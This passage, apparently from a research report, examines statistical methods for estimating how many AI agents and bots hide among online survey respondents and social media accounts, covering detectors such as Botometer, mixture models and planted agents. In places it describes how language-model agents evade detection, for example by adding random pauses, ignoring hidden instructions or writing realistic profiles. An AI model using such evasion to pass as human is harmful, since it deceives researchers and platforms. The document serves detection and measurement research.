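Overlap between detectors is most useful for estimating the number of hidden agents when the detectors miss agents for different reasons. A typing test and a video interview with randomly chosen participants would be a good pair, because skill at imitating keystrokes doesn't help an agent appear on camera. But the person who runs an agent could attend the interview in its place, so both detectors might miss the same accounts.

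Theodoro's success also depended on other conditions that are unlikely to hold for AI agents. His logs lost entries by accident, while agents that pass as people are designed to avoid detection, and the best of them may avoid every detector. The logs in his main experiment contained no false entries, but lists of suspected agents include humans. Together, his logs missed only about 7 percent of all actions, whereas nobody knows whether detectors have found most of the agents on a survey panel or only a few.

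No published study appears to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of hidden AI agents in an online population. Theodoro knew of no earlier work that had used it even for actions missing from agents' logs. A much older study, Ye and Wu's *Estimating the Size of Online Social Networks*, came closer to counting accounts. They collected the names of users whose posts appeared in a public Twitter feed between February 2009 and November 2010. Because Twitter was growing quickly, they compared each day's list only with the next day's. They estimated the pool of users at about 1.2 million, when Twitter reportedly had 175 million accounts.

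Ye and Wu recognised that the method had mostly counted people who posted every day. The feed sampled posts instead of users, so frequent posters were more likely to appear on both lists. They were counting all users, so they had no false positives, but users' unequal chances of capture still determined which population they had measured.

Researchers could try the method on AI agents using the public data from Zhang and colleagues' audit, from which they can work out which respondents failed each of the five tests. The large audit by Prolific's researchers can't serve as another list because it surveyed different people. An analysis of the five tests would have to account for the humans who fail them and for the similarity between the two tests that use hidden instructions. It could then give a range for the number of agents that such tests can catch, but not for the number that pass all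 five.

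## Can behaviour patterns give a share without identifying anyone?

A mixture model treats the behaviour of a population as a blend of human and agent behaviour and estimates the share of each, without having to classify any individual. Suppose that 10 percent of people and 50 percent of agents finish a survey page within 30 seconds. If 12 percent of a sample do so, 5 percent of the sample are agents. Each fast finisher has only about a one in five chance of being an agent, so the researcher still can't tell which participants are agents.

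With s for the share of agents, the general equation is

observed distribution = (1 − s) × human distribution + s × agent distribution

The Rogan-Gladen formula is the special case in which researchers observe only whether a detector flagged each participant.

The simplest version uses averages. If humans spend 60 seconds on a page, agents spend 20, and the crowd averages 58, then the agents' share s satisfies 58 = (1 − s) × 60 + s × 20, so s is 2/40, or 5 percent. If agents average 40 seconds instead, the same crowd average gives 2/20, or 10 percent. If the humans in this sample average 58 seconds rather than 60, there may be no agents at all.

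Chance adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 participants whose times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the 95 percent interval for s runs from 0.4 to 9.6 percent, even if the researcher knows both reference averages exactly.

Averages can also hide agents completely. If 5 percent of participants are agents that take 20 seconds and another 5 percent are agents that take 100, the crowd still averages 60. Researchers therefore usually compare whole distributions. They choose the value of s that makes the observed data most probable, which means maximising

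Σ log[(1 − s) × h(x) + s × a(x)]

Here h(x) and a(x) are the probabilities of behaviour x for a human and an agent, and the sum covers all participants.

### When the data determine the share

If researchers know both distributions, and the two differ, only one value of s is consistent with a large enough sample. If no value of s reproduces the observed times, at least one of the reference distributions is wrong. A good fit is weaker evidence that both are right, because a wrong agent distribution paired with a wrong share can fit just as well.

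If researchers know only the human distribution, they can calculate only a minimum share. Suppose half of known humans take more than 60 seconds, but only 45 percent of the crowd do. Even if everyone in that slow group is human, people like those in the reference sample make up at most 90 percent of the crowd, so at least 10 percent must be something else. The share of agents is exactly 10 percent only if agents never take more than 60 seconds. If a quarter of agents take that long, the share is 20 percent.

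If researchers know neither the human nor the agent distribution of a behaviour such as reading speed, many different mixes of the two could produce the same data. Researchers can get an estimate by assuming a shape for each distribution, such as a bell curve, but the model may then separate fast readers from slow ones rather than humans from agents. Using many survey answers at once gives the model more information. *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys* describes a model for finding a hidden class of respondents whose answers lack the usual human structure, and tests it on a Mechanical Turk political survey with known bots.

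Without known bots, such a model may classify careless humans as bots, as latent class models of several detectors can. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* applied a similar model to inattentive people and found that the class it identified agreed with attention checks. The paper recommends experiments with a clear criterion for carelessness, such as telling some participants to answer without reading.

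### Signals and the people they miscount

Each signal depends on an assumption about how people behave, and some people don't fit it.

| Signal | Assumption | People it may miscount as agents |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Agents are faster or steadier than people | Fast readers and people who have taken many similar surveys. If agents are slow, non-native speakers |
| Typing and pointer movement | People type unevenly and move a pointer continuously | Screen-reader users, and people who dictate, paste or use autofill |
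| Daily rhythm | People sleep at night and arrive independently | Shift workers, people abroad, and people who all respond to the same invitation |
| Near-duplicate answers | People choose their own words | People giving short or obvious answers, and non-native speakers using the same translation tool |
| Unusual answer patterns | People's answers to related questions follow a known structure | People with rare opinions, and those who misread a question |

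In a mixture estimate, humans who behave like agents cause an error only if they are more common in the sample than in the human reference data. Suppose agents never move a pointer, and neither do the 2 percent of a panel's human members who use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud and is controlled from the keyboard. If the reference data come only from students who use a mouse, a panel with 1 percent agents will appear to have 3 percent.

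Daily rhythm and duplication are often better evidence that participants are coordinated than that they are software. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, a survey about a 24-day fire in Tustin, California, reports extensive infiltration by bots. The evidence included unexplained surges at certain hours, many questionnaires started or finished at the same moment, fast completion, and similar email addresses. Unlike those in earlier bot attacks, the written answers made sense. The researchers concluded that bots had become more sophisticated, but a click farm would leave much the same evidence.

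### Estimating the share of random answerers

*Supervised Classes, Unsupervised Mixing Proportions* (Ilagan and Falk, 2022) presents a mixture method for Likert questionnaires, in which people rate statements on a scale such as 1 to 5. The method models how humans and bots answer using one dataset, then estimates the share of bots in another. The share of bots in the first dataset can't serve as the estimate, because the researcher decides how many to include.

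The study used answers from 1,070 unpaid volunteers who had completed a 32-item questionnaire about humour, and simulated 2,000 bots that picked every answer at random. It reduced each respondent's answers to four numbers. One was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of answers lies from the human average, allowing for how the answers usually vary together. Another was the correlation between the respondent's answers and the average answers. The other two measured consistency in different ways.

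The method fits a multidimensional bell curve to the known humans and another to the simulated bots. It then holds both curves fixed and finds the share of bots that makes the new sample most probable. In a demonstration using the first two measures on 50 humans and 50 bots, it estimated the share of bots at 58.4 percent, when the true share was 50 percent. It flagged all 50 bots and 8 of the humans.

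Ilagan and Falk also ran simulations in which bots made up between 5 and 95 percent of the sample. With 400 known humans to learn from, the method classified at least 95 percent of respondents correctly, whatever the share of bots. With 100, it classified at least 85 percent correctly. These figures measure how well the method classified individuals, so they don't directly show how close its estimate came to the true share of bots.

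The method did worse when the simulated bots didn't match the real ones. When the bots in the sample tended to choose the middle of the scale instead of choosing uniformly, accuracy fell to as low as 80 percent, and learning from more humans no longer reliably helped.

An autonomous language-model agent would be a much more serious mismatch, because it reads the questions and gives related answers to related items, while all the bots in these tests ignored the questions. Westwood's agent was almost perfectly consistent on one questionnaire. The method would probably count such an agent as human, so its estimate of the bot share would fall as agents replaced scripted bots, as would the failure rate on attention checks. Researchers could use recorded answers from real agents instead of simulated bots, but they would have to guess which agents were in the sample.

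### AI writing in peer reviews

Liang and colleagues used the same equation on text. They took the human distribution from reviews written for ICLR, a machine learning conference, between 2018 and 2022, and the AI distribution from reviews a language model wrote when given the same papers and reviewing instructions. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each set of reviews. By treating the adjectives as independent, they could calculate how probable any sentence was under each distribution.

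The tests used known mixtures of AI reviews and human reviews from before ChatGPT, with the AI share set at levels from zero to 25 percent. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR 2023 and for NeurIPS 2022, a conference the method had not learned from. For CoRL, a robotics conference, they were within 2.4 points.

The team then applied the method to real reviews from the first conferences after ChatGPT's release.

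| Conference | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The true AI share before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so roughly 2 points of each later estimate may be error. An error of that size is too small to explain the increases of 4 to 9 points for the first three conferences. The estimate of 16.9 percent for EMNLP, a language processing conference, is less certain because there were no earlier reviews to compare it with. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant increase.

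These are shares of sentences that a model had written or substantially changed. The estimate barely rose when the team had ChatGPT correct only the grammar and typing errors in human reviews, but the method did count text as AI-written when ChatGPT had expanded it from a reviewer's outline. Many of the sentences counted as AI text in the real reviews could therefore contain a person's own judgments.

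The calibration test also used AI reviews that the researchers had generated themselves, and real reviewers may use different models and instructions. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a classifier on reviews from a single model and prompt, and warns that such text may be easier to recognise than real AI-assisted reviews. Liang and colleagues add that a large change in the number of non-native English-speaking reviewers could distort their estimates.

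The earlier figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that AI fully generated about 21 percent of the official reviews for ICLR 2026. This estimate can't be compared directly with the earlier 10.6 percent, because it counts whole reviews instead of sentences and comes from classifying each review.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that language models were helping to write 89 percent of papers in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research, by the end of 2025. The estimated share of paragraphs was lower, at 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections, because a paper counts if a model helped with any part of it.

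A model with only two classes, human and AI, becomes hard to interpret when people and AI produce most writing together. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of human essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. Liang and colleagues' test looked at adjectives rather than meaning, so the two results don't conflict. But if grammar corrections by current models also change people's vocabulary, Liang and colleagues' method would count some lightly edited human text as AI.

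### Browsing agents in the laboratory

Agents that operate a web browser leave other traces, such as clicks, keystrokes and connection settings. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students on a test website, where both groups booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Three agents normally typed one key at a time, with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students' gaps were far longer and more varied. Three other agents pasted their text, and none of the seven scrolled smoothly.

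Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, analysed network addresses, connection settings and browser details, rather than behaviour, from 1,383 visits by six agents, older automation tools and the researchers themselves. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, tried to separate agents from people and scripted bots in 720 visits to shopping pages.

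Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, assumed the visitor was an agent and tried to work out which of 14 language models was operating it from only its actions and their timing. The table gives some results as F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100 percent.

| Study | Human comparison | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 56 students | F1 of 99.9% from behaviour, 82% from browser details |
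| Kang and colleagues | 30 people | Accuracy of 100% from behaviour, 86% from the timing of page requests |
| Fayolle and colleagues | The researchers, on two computers | Accuracy of 99.3% from all signals, 60% from network addresses, 45% from encryption settings |
| Xu and Li | 12 people | Average accuracy of 95.8% |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | None | F1 of up to 96% in identifying the model |

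These results show that current agents leave distinctive traces, but they are a poor basis for estimating prevalence. Correctly classifying all thirty people as human is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 9.5 percent. When Kang and colleagues used only the timing of requests, they recognised people particularly poorly, with an F1 score for humans of 54 percent, the lowest of any group.

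Some of the accuracy may come from the design of the tests. All the people in that study used the same laptop, so connection settings could have identified the machine instead of its user. The team removed the settings most likely to do this, and the behavioural data still gave a perfect score. But that data included which pages each visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run, which could have helped identify them. This clue would be missing in a paid survey, where an agent has to open the last page to collect the reward.

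The human comparison groups were also narrow. Undergraduates at one university can't represent older people or people who use screen readers, and the two computers in the study by Fayolle and colleagues don't cover the range of machines on a real panel. Fayolle and colleagues, like Conjointly, found agents on a user's own computer harder to recognise than those running in the cloud.

The agent distribution also varies with the software around the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on models in one agent program did little better than chance when the same models ran in another. Training on both programs brought the F1 score back to between 74 and 81 percent. Even products with the same name can behave differently. ChatGPT's agent pasted its text in Wang and colleagues' study but typed it character by character in Kang and colleagues' study, perhaps because the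 two teams tested different versions.

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's system detected only one. The comparison favours their classifier because it was trained on those same seven agents. Cloudflare has to handle unfamiliar software and a much wider range of people, and it would anger its customers if it blocked many of their visitors. Xu and Li argue that recognising agents reliably from their behaviour will require large, representative collections of traffic, which gives companies like Cloudflare an advantage over academic researchers.

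### When the reference samples go out of date

Both reference distributions change over time, a problem known as drift. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 10 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 1.9 percent of sentences in a new collection, the estimated AI share is 10 percent. But people who read a lot of AI text may start using words that are common in it. If the human rate has risen to 1.45 percent, the true AI share is only about 5 percent. If instead the human rate is still 1 percent but a new model uses the word in only 4 percent of sentences, the true share is 30 percent.

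Human writing was already changing before people could imitate chatbots. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detection methods on abstracts written between 2010 and 2020. One method estimated that AI had generated 2.3 percent of the sentences from 2010 and 15.1 percent of those from 2020, although people had written all of them. Researchers could easily mistake such a trend for growing AI use. The paper's own method, which adjusts to the text it examines, had a roughly constant error over the decade.

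The paper also points out that researchers have no reliably labelled human text from after 2022. Therefore, nobody can repeat Liang and colleagues' calibration test on ordinary writing from 2026. To label new text reliably, researchers would have to watch people write, which might change how those people write.

Agents can change even faster than human writing. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during a four-month study. In the page-time example, suppose that agents remain 5 percent of the crowd but a new release takes 50 seconds instead of 20. The crowd's average rises from 58 to 59.5 seconds, and a researcher who still assumes 20 would estimate the agents' share at 1.25 percent.

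When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random pauses between an agent's actions, their classifier's performance dropped sharply, but it largely recovered after they trained it on recordings with the same kind of pauses. To retrain a classifier this way, someone estimating prevalence would need recordings of the agents in use, and they can't get these for agents that nobody has identified.

A researcher can reduce the problem by collecting new reference data for every survey, having some people answer it in person and running several current agents through it in the same week. The mix of agents in the crowd would still be unknown, so it would be better to calculate the share separately for each agent and report the range. In the original example, if one agent averages 20 seconds and another averages 40, the range is 5 to 10 percent, and any mix of the two gives a share within it. If the crowd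 includes agents that the researcher didn't test, the true share could be well outside that range. For example, if the agents in the crowd average 55 seconds, their share is 40 percent.

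## How many social media accounts are automated, and who can check the figure?

Researchers have been estimating the share of automated accounts on social networks for much longer than they have been looking for AI agents in surveys. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts on Twitter (now X) were bots, a figure researchers still quote. The study predates agents driven by language models, so it counted scripted bots.

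### Where the range came from

The team monitored about a tenth of public tweets for three months from October 2015 and found roughly 14 million accounts that tweeted often enough to be included in the study. They described each account by 1,150 features, such as the length of its screen name, the time between its tweets and how often it used verbs. A machine-learning model used these features to score each account from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that looked more like known bots.

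The researchers trained the model on two sets of labelled accounts. The first had about 15,000 bots that an earlier project had caught with honeypots, plus 16,000 humans. The second had 3,000 accounts, 300 from each tenth of the score range, which people labelled after looking at each public profile for about 35 seconds.

For each model, the team then chose the threshold score that classified the most labelled accounts correctly, and counted accounts above it as bots. A model trained only on the honeypot data classified 9 percent of the 14 million accounts as bots. Models trained only on the hand-labelled accounts, which included newer and more humanlike bots, classified up to 15 percent as bots. The range therefore reflects the choice of training data rather than sampling error, which is very small with 14 million accounts.

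The hand labels were not very reliable. Annotators had examples to follow but no precise instructions, and two annotators labelling the same account agreed 75 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.41. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 58 percent of accounts. Varol and colleagues thought the results suggested "high confidence in the annotation process", which seems to overstate the labels' reliability.

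Against the annotators' labels, the detector had a false positive rate of 15 percent and missed 11 percent of bots. Using these rates to adjust a flagged share of 15 percent would lower the estimated prevalence too far, to zero, because the hand-labelled set had a far higher proportion of borderline accounts than Twitter did. But even after the team weighted the results to match the 14 million accounts, the honeypot-trained model disagreed with the annotators on 14 percent of accounts, roughly the same share as the study counted as bots.

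### A detector that flagged Congress

The team released its detector as a free tool, later named Botometer, and hundreds of studies used it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran it every day for three months on 4,134 accounts, including those of German and American politicians and some that openly identified themselves as bots.

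They then simulated a population with 15 percent bots and applied a strict threshold of 0.76, which an earlier German study had used. Of the accounts above the threshold, 41 percent were human, and the tool missed about 80 percent of the bots. It would therefore have flagged about 5 percent of accounts as bots, a third of the true share. If only 5 percent of the population were bots, about 70 percent of the flagged accounts would be human.

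Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 percent of the openly labelled bots were above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found only one whose account was partly automated, with Facebook posts also appearing automatically on Twitter. They acknowledged that a newer version of Botometer performed better overall.

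Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) argued in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that most of the accounts Botometer flagged as bots belonged to people. In April 2018, Botometer gave 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter a bot score above 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4 percent, perhaps because Botometer's developers had added those accounts to its training data as human examples.

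The share of bots that researchers found with Botometer varied enormously with the threshold and the population.

| Accounts | Threshold | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties, 2017 | 0.76 | 9.9% |
| Followers of German parties, 2019 | 0.76 | 51.8% |
| The same followers, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Accounts that tweeted about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 0.5 | 3.9% |
| Accounts that repeated misinformation in India | 0.9 on two scores | 0.8% |

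*Duplicating Deceit* (2025), the source of the last row, used a high threshold to avoid false positives. The jump among German followers is more likely due to the tool, or to which accounts each team scored, than to a fivefold increase in bots within 20 months. Botometer gave high bot scores to inactive accounts and those that had tweeted only once.

Gallwitz and Kreil examined 109 of the German followers flagged in 2019 and found no bots. They also checked 121 of the flagged vaccine accounts and found no sign of automation in 116. The other five were harmless; one, for example, posted research jobs.

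Even with no bots found among 109 accounts, up to 2.7 percent of the flagged followers, about 7,300 accounts, could be bots. The vaccine sample left out 11 accounts that no longer existed, and deleted accounts are more likely than others to have been bots. But even if all 11 were bots, seven in eight of the flagged accounts would have been human.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that estimating prevalence by counting scores above a threshold is circular, because researchers need to know the share of bots to set the best threshold. Suppose a score is equally common among bots and humans. In a training sample that is half bots, an account with that score has a 50 percent chance of being a bot, but where bots are 10 percent of accounts, it has only a 10 percent chance. Botometer later offered a second score that assumed a prevalence of 15 percent, a figure from the 2017 study, so new estimates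 based on that score depended on the earlier one.

This is a good argument against raw counts, but researchers can still use a classifier, because the Rogan-Gladen correction works at any threshold if they know the error rates. With Botometer they usually didn't know them, and a false positive rate that can fall from 47 to 0.4 percent in a year is hard to correct for.

Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's makers, object that Gallwitz and Kreil tested the tool on public figures, whose accounts often have professional staff, changed their definition of a bot, and condemned a whole field based on one detector. The objection about public figures doesn't apply to the 121 vaccine accounts, which came from the original study's list of bots, or to the 109 party followers, whom Gallwitz and Kreil found by repeating the German study. The objection about definitions has some merit,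 since Botometer's definition includes partly automated accounts and Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for malicious ones. Both sides agree that detection is unreliable, and Cresci and colleagues call it "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

### Twitter's hundred accounts a day

Twitter used human reviewers instead of a public classifier to estimate how many of its accounts were false or spam. In its reply to Musk's counterclaims, reproduced in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), the company said it drew 100 accounts a day at random from its monetizable daily users, or about 9,000 a quarter. More than one person reviewed each account, using public and private data. Twitter estimated that fewer than 5 percent were false or spam, but warned that it had applied "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

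Musk's weakest point was his ridicule of the sample's size. If 5 percent of 9,000 randomly chosen accounts are false, the margin of error is less than half a percentage point, however many users the platform has. *Counting bots better* (2022), on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, and an earlier post there defend Twitter's approach because a small sample lets reviewers examine each account carefully.

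Musk's stronger complaint was that nobody outside Twitter knew how its reviewers decided which accounts were false. If the reviewers missed half of the false accounts, a measured share of 4 percent would mean a true share of 8 percent, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. Twitter said it had explained its criteria to Musk's team, but the team denied this.

Musk's experts reported that a third of visible Twitter accounts might have been false or spam in early July 2022, and inferred that the share among daily users was at least 10 percent. Twitter replied that the experts had used a public web tool that had rated Musk's own account a likely bot, and that their data omitted some daily users and included accounts that were not daily users.

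Outsiders couldn't determine how many Twitter accounts were automated because they lacked Twitter's private data on each account, a limitation Botometer's makers noted in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022).

The court case came closer to an independent check. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al* (McCormick, 2022), the judge called Musk's wider demands for data "absurdly broad" because they could have covered trillions of data points. But she ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the last quarter of 2021 and to show how it had selected them. Only approved lawyers and data scientists could see the data. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the court had ruled on whether Twitter's figure was right.

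A later case won't establish how many Twitter accounts were bots either, because it concerns what Musk told investors, and a court can decide that without counting bots. In 2026 a jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter's shareholders during the takeover. A judge upheld the verdict in July but cleared him on part of it, according to Reuters' *US judge rejects Elon Musk’s bid to set aside Twitter fraud verdict* (2026). Musk appealed in November, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026).

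### Using a weak classifier without trusting it

A platform can use two-phase sampling to estimate how many accounts are automated, even with a classifier it doesn't trust. The classifier only sorts accounts into groups. Human reviewers then carefully check a random sample from each group, and the estimate uses their findings.

Suppose a classifier marks 10 percent of accounts as automated. Reviewers check 200 marked accounts and find that 60 percent are automated, then check 200 unmarked accounts and find 2 percent. The estimated share is

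0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 7.8 percent

With w for a group's share of all accounts, q for the share of its checked accounts that are automated, and n for the number checked,

variance = w₁² × q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ + w₂² × q₂(1 − q₂)/n₂

This gives a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. Checking 400 accounts at random without the classifier would give 2.6 points.

The Rogan-Gladen formula requires the classifier's error rates, which often come from another sample. Here the reviewers measure the classifier's errors in the population they are studying, so a bad classifier can waste effort but doesn't bias the estimate. If this classifier had marked accounts at random, the margin of error would have been 3.4 points.

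The unmarked accounts matter most because there are so many of them. The 2 percent corresponds to four accounts, but they contribute 1.8 of the 7.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about their number produces 87 percent of the variance. Checking 110 marked and 290 unmarked accounts would reduce the margin of error to 1.7 points.

A platform that already has a random sample of accounts can apply a classifier afterwards to improve its estimate. In StatsChat's example, reviewers find 54 bots among 1,000 randomly chosen accounts, which gives an estimate of 5.4 percent and an interval from 4.0 to 6.8. A classifier flags 74 of the same 1,000 accounts, including 50 of the 54 bots, and flags 7.2 percent of accounts across the whole platform. Combining the reviewers' results with the classifier's gives an estimate of 5.3 percent and a narrower interval, from 4.4 to 6.2. When researchers draw the sample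 first, a poor classifier improves the estimate little or not at all, but does not make it worse.

Varol and colleagues had almost everything they needed for such an estimate. They had hand-labelled 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range and knew how many of the 14 million accounts fell into each tenth. Multiplying each tenth's share of bots by its number of accounts, then adding the results, would have given an estimate of the number of bots that didn't depend on any threshold.

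The result would still have depended on how accurate the annotators were. In the example with 7.8 percent, if annotators recognise only half of the automated accounts and mislabel no humans, the true share is 15.6 percent. If they find every automated account but mistake 2 percent of humans for bots, it is about 5.9 percent. Two-phase sampling needs a check that can recognise an agent, and a language model with a plausible profile could easily pass a 35-second review.

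### The case for an outside audit

Platforms are in the best position to check how many of their accounts are automated, but they also have a financial interest in the result. Moore (2023), in *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty*, therefore argues for regular audits by an independent body, with methods that outsiders can examine.

The platforms' own figures are hard to interpret. In 2012 Facebook reported about 83 million duplicate or false accounts. Such accounts made up 13 to 14 percent of its users by 2017 and about 16 percent from 2018 to 2020, or 448 million accounts in 2020. These totals include second accounts belonging to real people and profiles for pets, so they are a poor measure of automation.

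Facebook also reported acting against 17.6 billion fake accounts in three and a half years, more than six times its number of monthly users. This figure includes only accounts that Facebook or its users caught, so it doesn't show how many fake accounts remained. It could rise because there were more fakes or because detection improved.

Twitter reported a share below 5 percent year after year from 2013, even though it switched from counting monthly users to daily ones and carried out several large purges. Moore finds this suspicious, but "below 5 percent" is only an upper limit. It would have stayed true if the share had doubled from 2 to 4 percent, so it was of little use for tracking change. Instagram published no figure, and Snapchat's owner said it had not determined how many people had several accounts.

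When Moore wrote, neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor the UK's Online Safety Bill required platforms to count or audit their accounts. Academic research couldn't make up for this, because 77 percent of the 333 relevant studies he found were mainly or entirely about Twitter and only 4.5 percent examined Facebook or Instagram.

A useful audit would begin with a random sample from the platform's complete list of accounts and give the auditors access to login records. The auditors would also need to measure their reviewers' error rates by including planted agents and accounts of people whose identities they have confirmed. They could publish those error rates without the signals the reviewers use, since publishing every signal would help operators avoid detection. McCormick's order suggests that the privacy problem is manageable, because a small group can examine confidential accounts under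 supervision.

An audit should also report more than a single total, because a platform with few bots overall could still have one political debate full of them. *BotPercent* (2023) estimated the share of bots separately for different Twitter communities and found large differences between communities and over time. Botometer's makers also found more automated activity in discussions of cryptocurrency than of cats.

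### Old figures in new papers

Outside researchers have access to less data than they did in 2017. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) traces the public's use of Botometer, which peaked at 79,621 checks in January 2023. Twitter then restricted the interface that outside programs used to collect its data. Botometer still handled about 520 checks a day in June, but by early July it handled none.

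Recent papers therefore rely on figures from before the restrictions. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites the range of 9 to 15 percent and gives its date. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), published in October, cites Twitter's old limit of 5 percent alongside industry measurements that it says are subject to substantial error. It also uses a collection in which 43 percent of accounts and 52 percent of posts are labeled as bots, but the 43 percent can't be used as an estimate for the whole platform.

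The data used to test new detectors have a similar weakness. The labels in TwiBot-22, a collection of a million Twitter accounts, come from combining hand-written rules with the outputs of seven earlier classifiers. A new detector can score well by making the same mistakes as those rules and classifiers. The collection also dates from before language-model agents were common, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector would recognise one.

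### The price of a fake account

Researchers can also study the market that supplies fake accounts. Most platforms text a code to anyone who registers, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell access to phone numbers that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these prices for more than 500 platforms, which a Cambridge team launched in December 2025. The team identified 17 vendors, kept the ten with the most web traffic, and uses four at a time to calculate the index.

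In the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Across all countries, a verification for X cost about 10 cents, so 10,000 would cost roughly $1,000.

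When the team tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, it succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent of the time with another, largely because platforms can recognise and block many virtual phone numbers. At the average American price, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second if buyers also pay for failed attempts.

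Before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns increased demand, because accounts on these apps display a phone number and a local number looks more convincing. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where a campaign can use accounts from any country. Prices can also rise when supply falls, for example because a platform blocks more numbers, so the increases are suggestive but don't measure how many accounts the campaigns bought.

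The index also tracks how many verifications vendors have in stock, which runs to millions for the United States and the United Kingdom. Each verification could be used to create an account, but many may never be used. Vendors can also use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so adding up the stock would count the same card many times. A buyer may operate the account by hand, with a script or with a language model. The university mentions one network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, but the price of a verification doesn't depend on whether a person or a program writes the posts.

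## How far do estimates hold when agents try to pass as people?

A replacement account costs between a few cents and a few dollars, so an operator can afford to lose some accounts to a detector and change how the next ones behave. Agents that adapt this way escape detection, so the flagged group increasingly consists of the agents that are easiest to catch. An estimate based on that group describes only those agents.

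Suppose agents double from 2 to 4 percent of a panel of 10,000 participants, while a detector's sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The detector never flags a human.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged | 160 (1.6%) | 120 (1.2%) |
| Missed | 40 | 280 |
| Estimated prevalence, assuming a sensitivity of 0.8 | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Prevalence doubled and the number of undetected agents rose sevenfold, but a researcher who kept using the original sensitivity would report that prevalence had fallen by a quarter.

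A detector's sensitivity can fall even if no agent changes its behavior. Suppose a platform has 100 crude agents, which its detector catches 90 percent of the time, and 100 capable ones, which it catches 10 percent of the time. The first screening catches half of the 200. If the platform expels those, 10 crude and 90 capable agents remain, and a second screening catches only 18 of them.

Other methods also undercount these agents. Capable agents pass attention checks, ignore hidden instructions and stay off every list in a capture-recapture study, and a mixture model classifies them as human. If several methods give a low figure, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the figure is right.

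New technology can have the same effect without anyone trying to beat a particular detector. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) examined fox8, a network of Twitter accounts that used a language model to write posts. Botometer scored the accounts near zero, meaning they looked human. Yang and Menczer could identify them only because some accidentally posted text that gave them away. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) also found that existing detectors did worse on accounts driven by language models, probably because the models could write realistic profiles.

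### Planting agents to measure sensitivity

Researchers can estimate how many agents a detector misses by planting some. Suppose a platform lets them add 50 agents without telling the detector's staff which accounts they are. The detector flags 20 of them, so its sensitivity to these agents is 40 percent. If it also flags 80 other accounts and never flags humans, the platform has about 80 / 0.4 = 200 agents besides the planted ones.

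This is capture-recapture with the planted agents as the marked animals. With A planted agents, k of them flagged, and F flags in total,

estimated number of real agents = (F − k) × A / k

With only 50 planted agents, the 95 percent interval for the sensitivity runs from 26 to 55 percent, which puts the estimate at roughly 150 to 300 real agents. That range doesn't account for chance variation in the other 80 flags.

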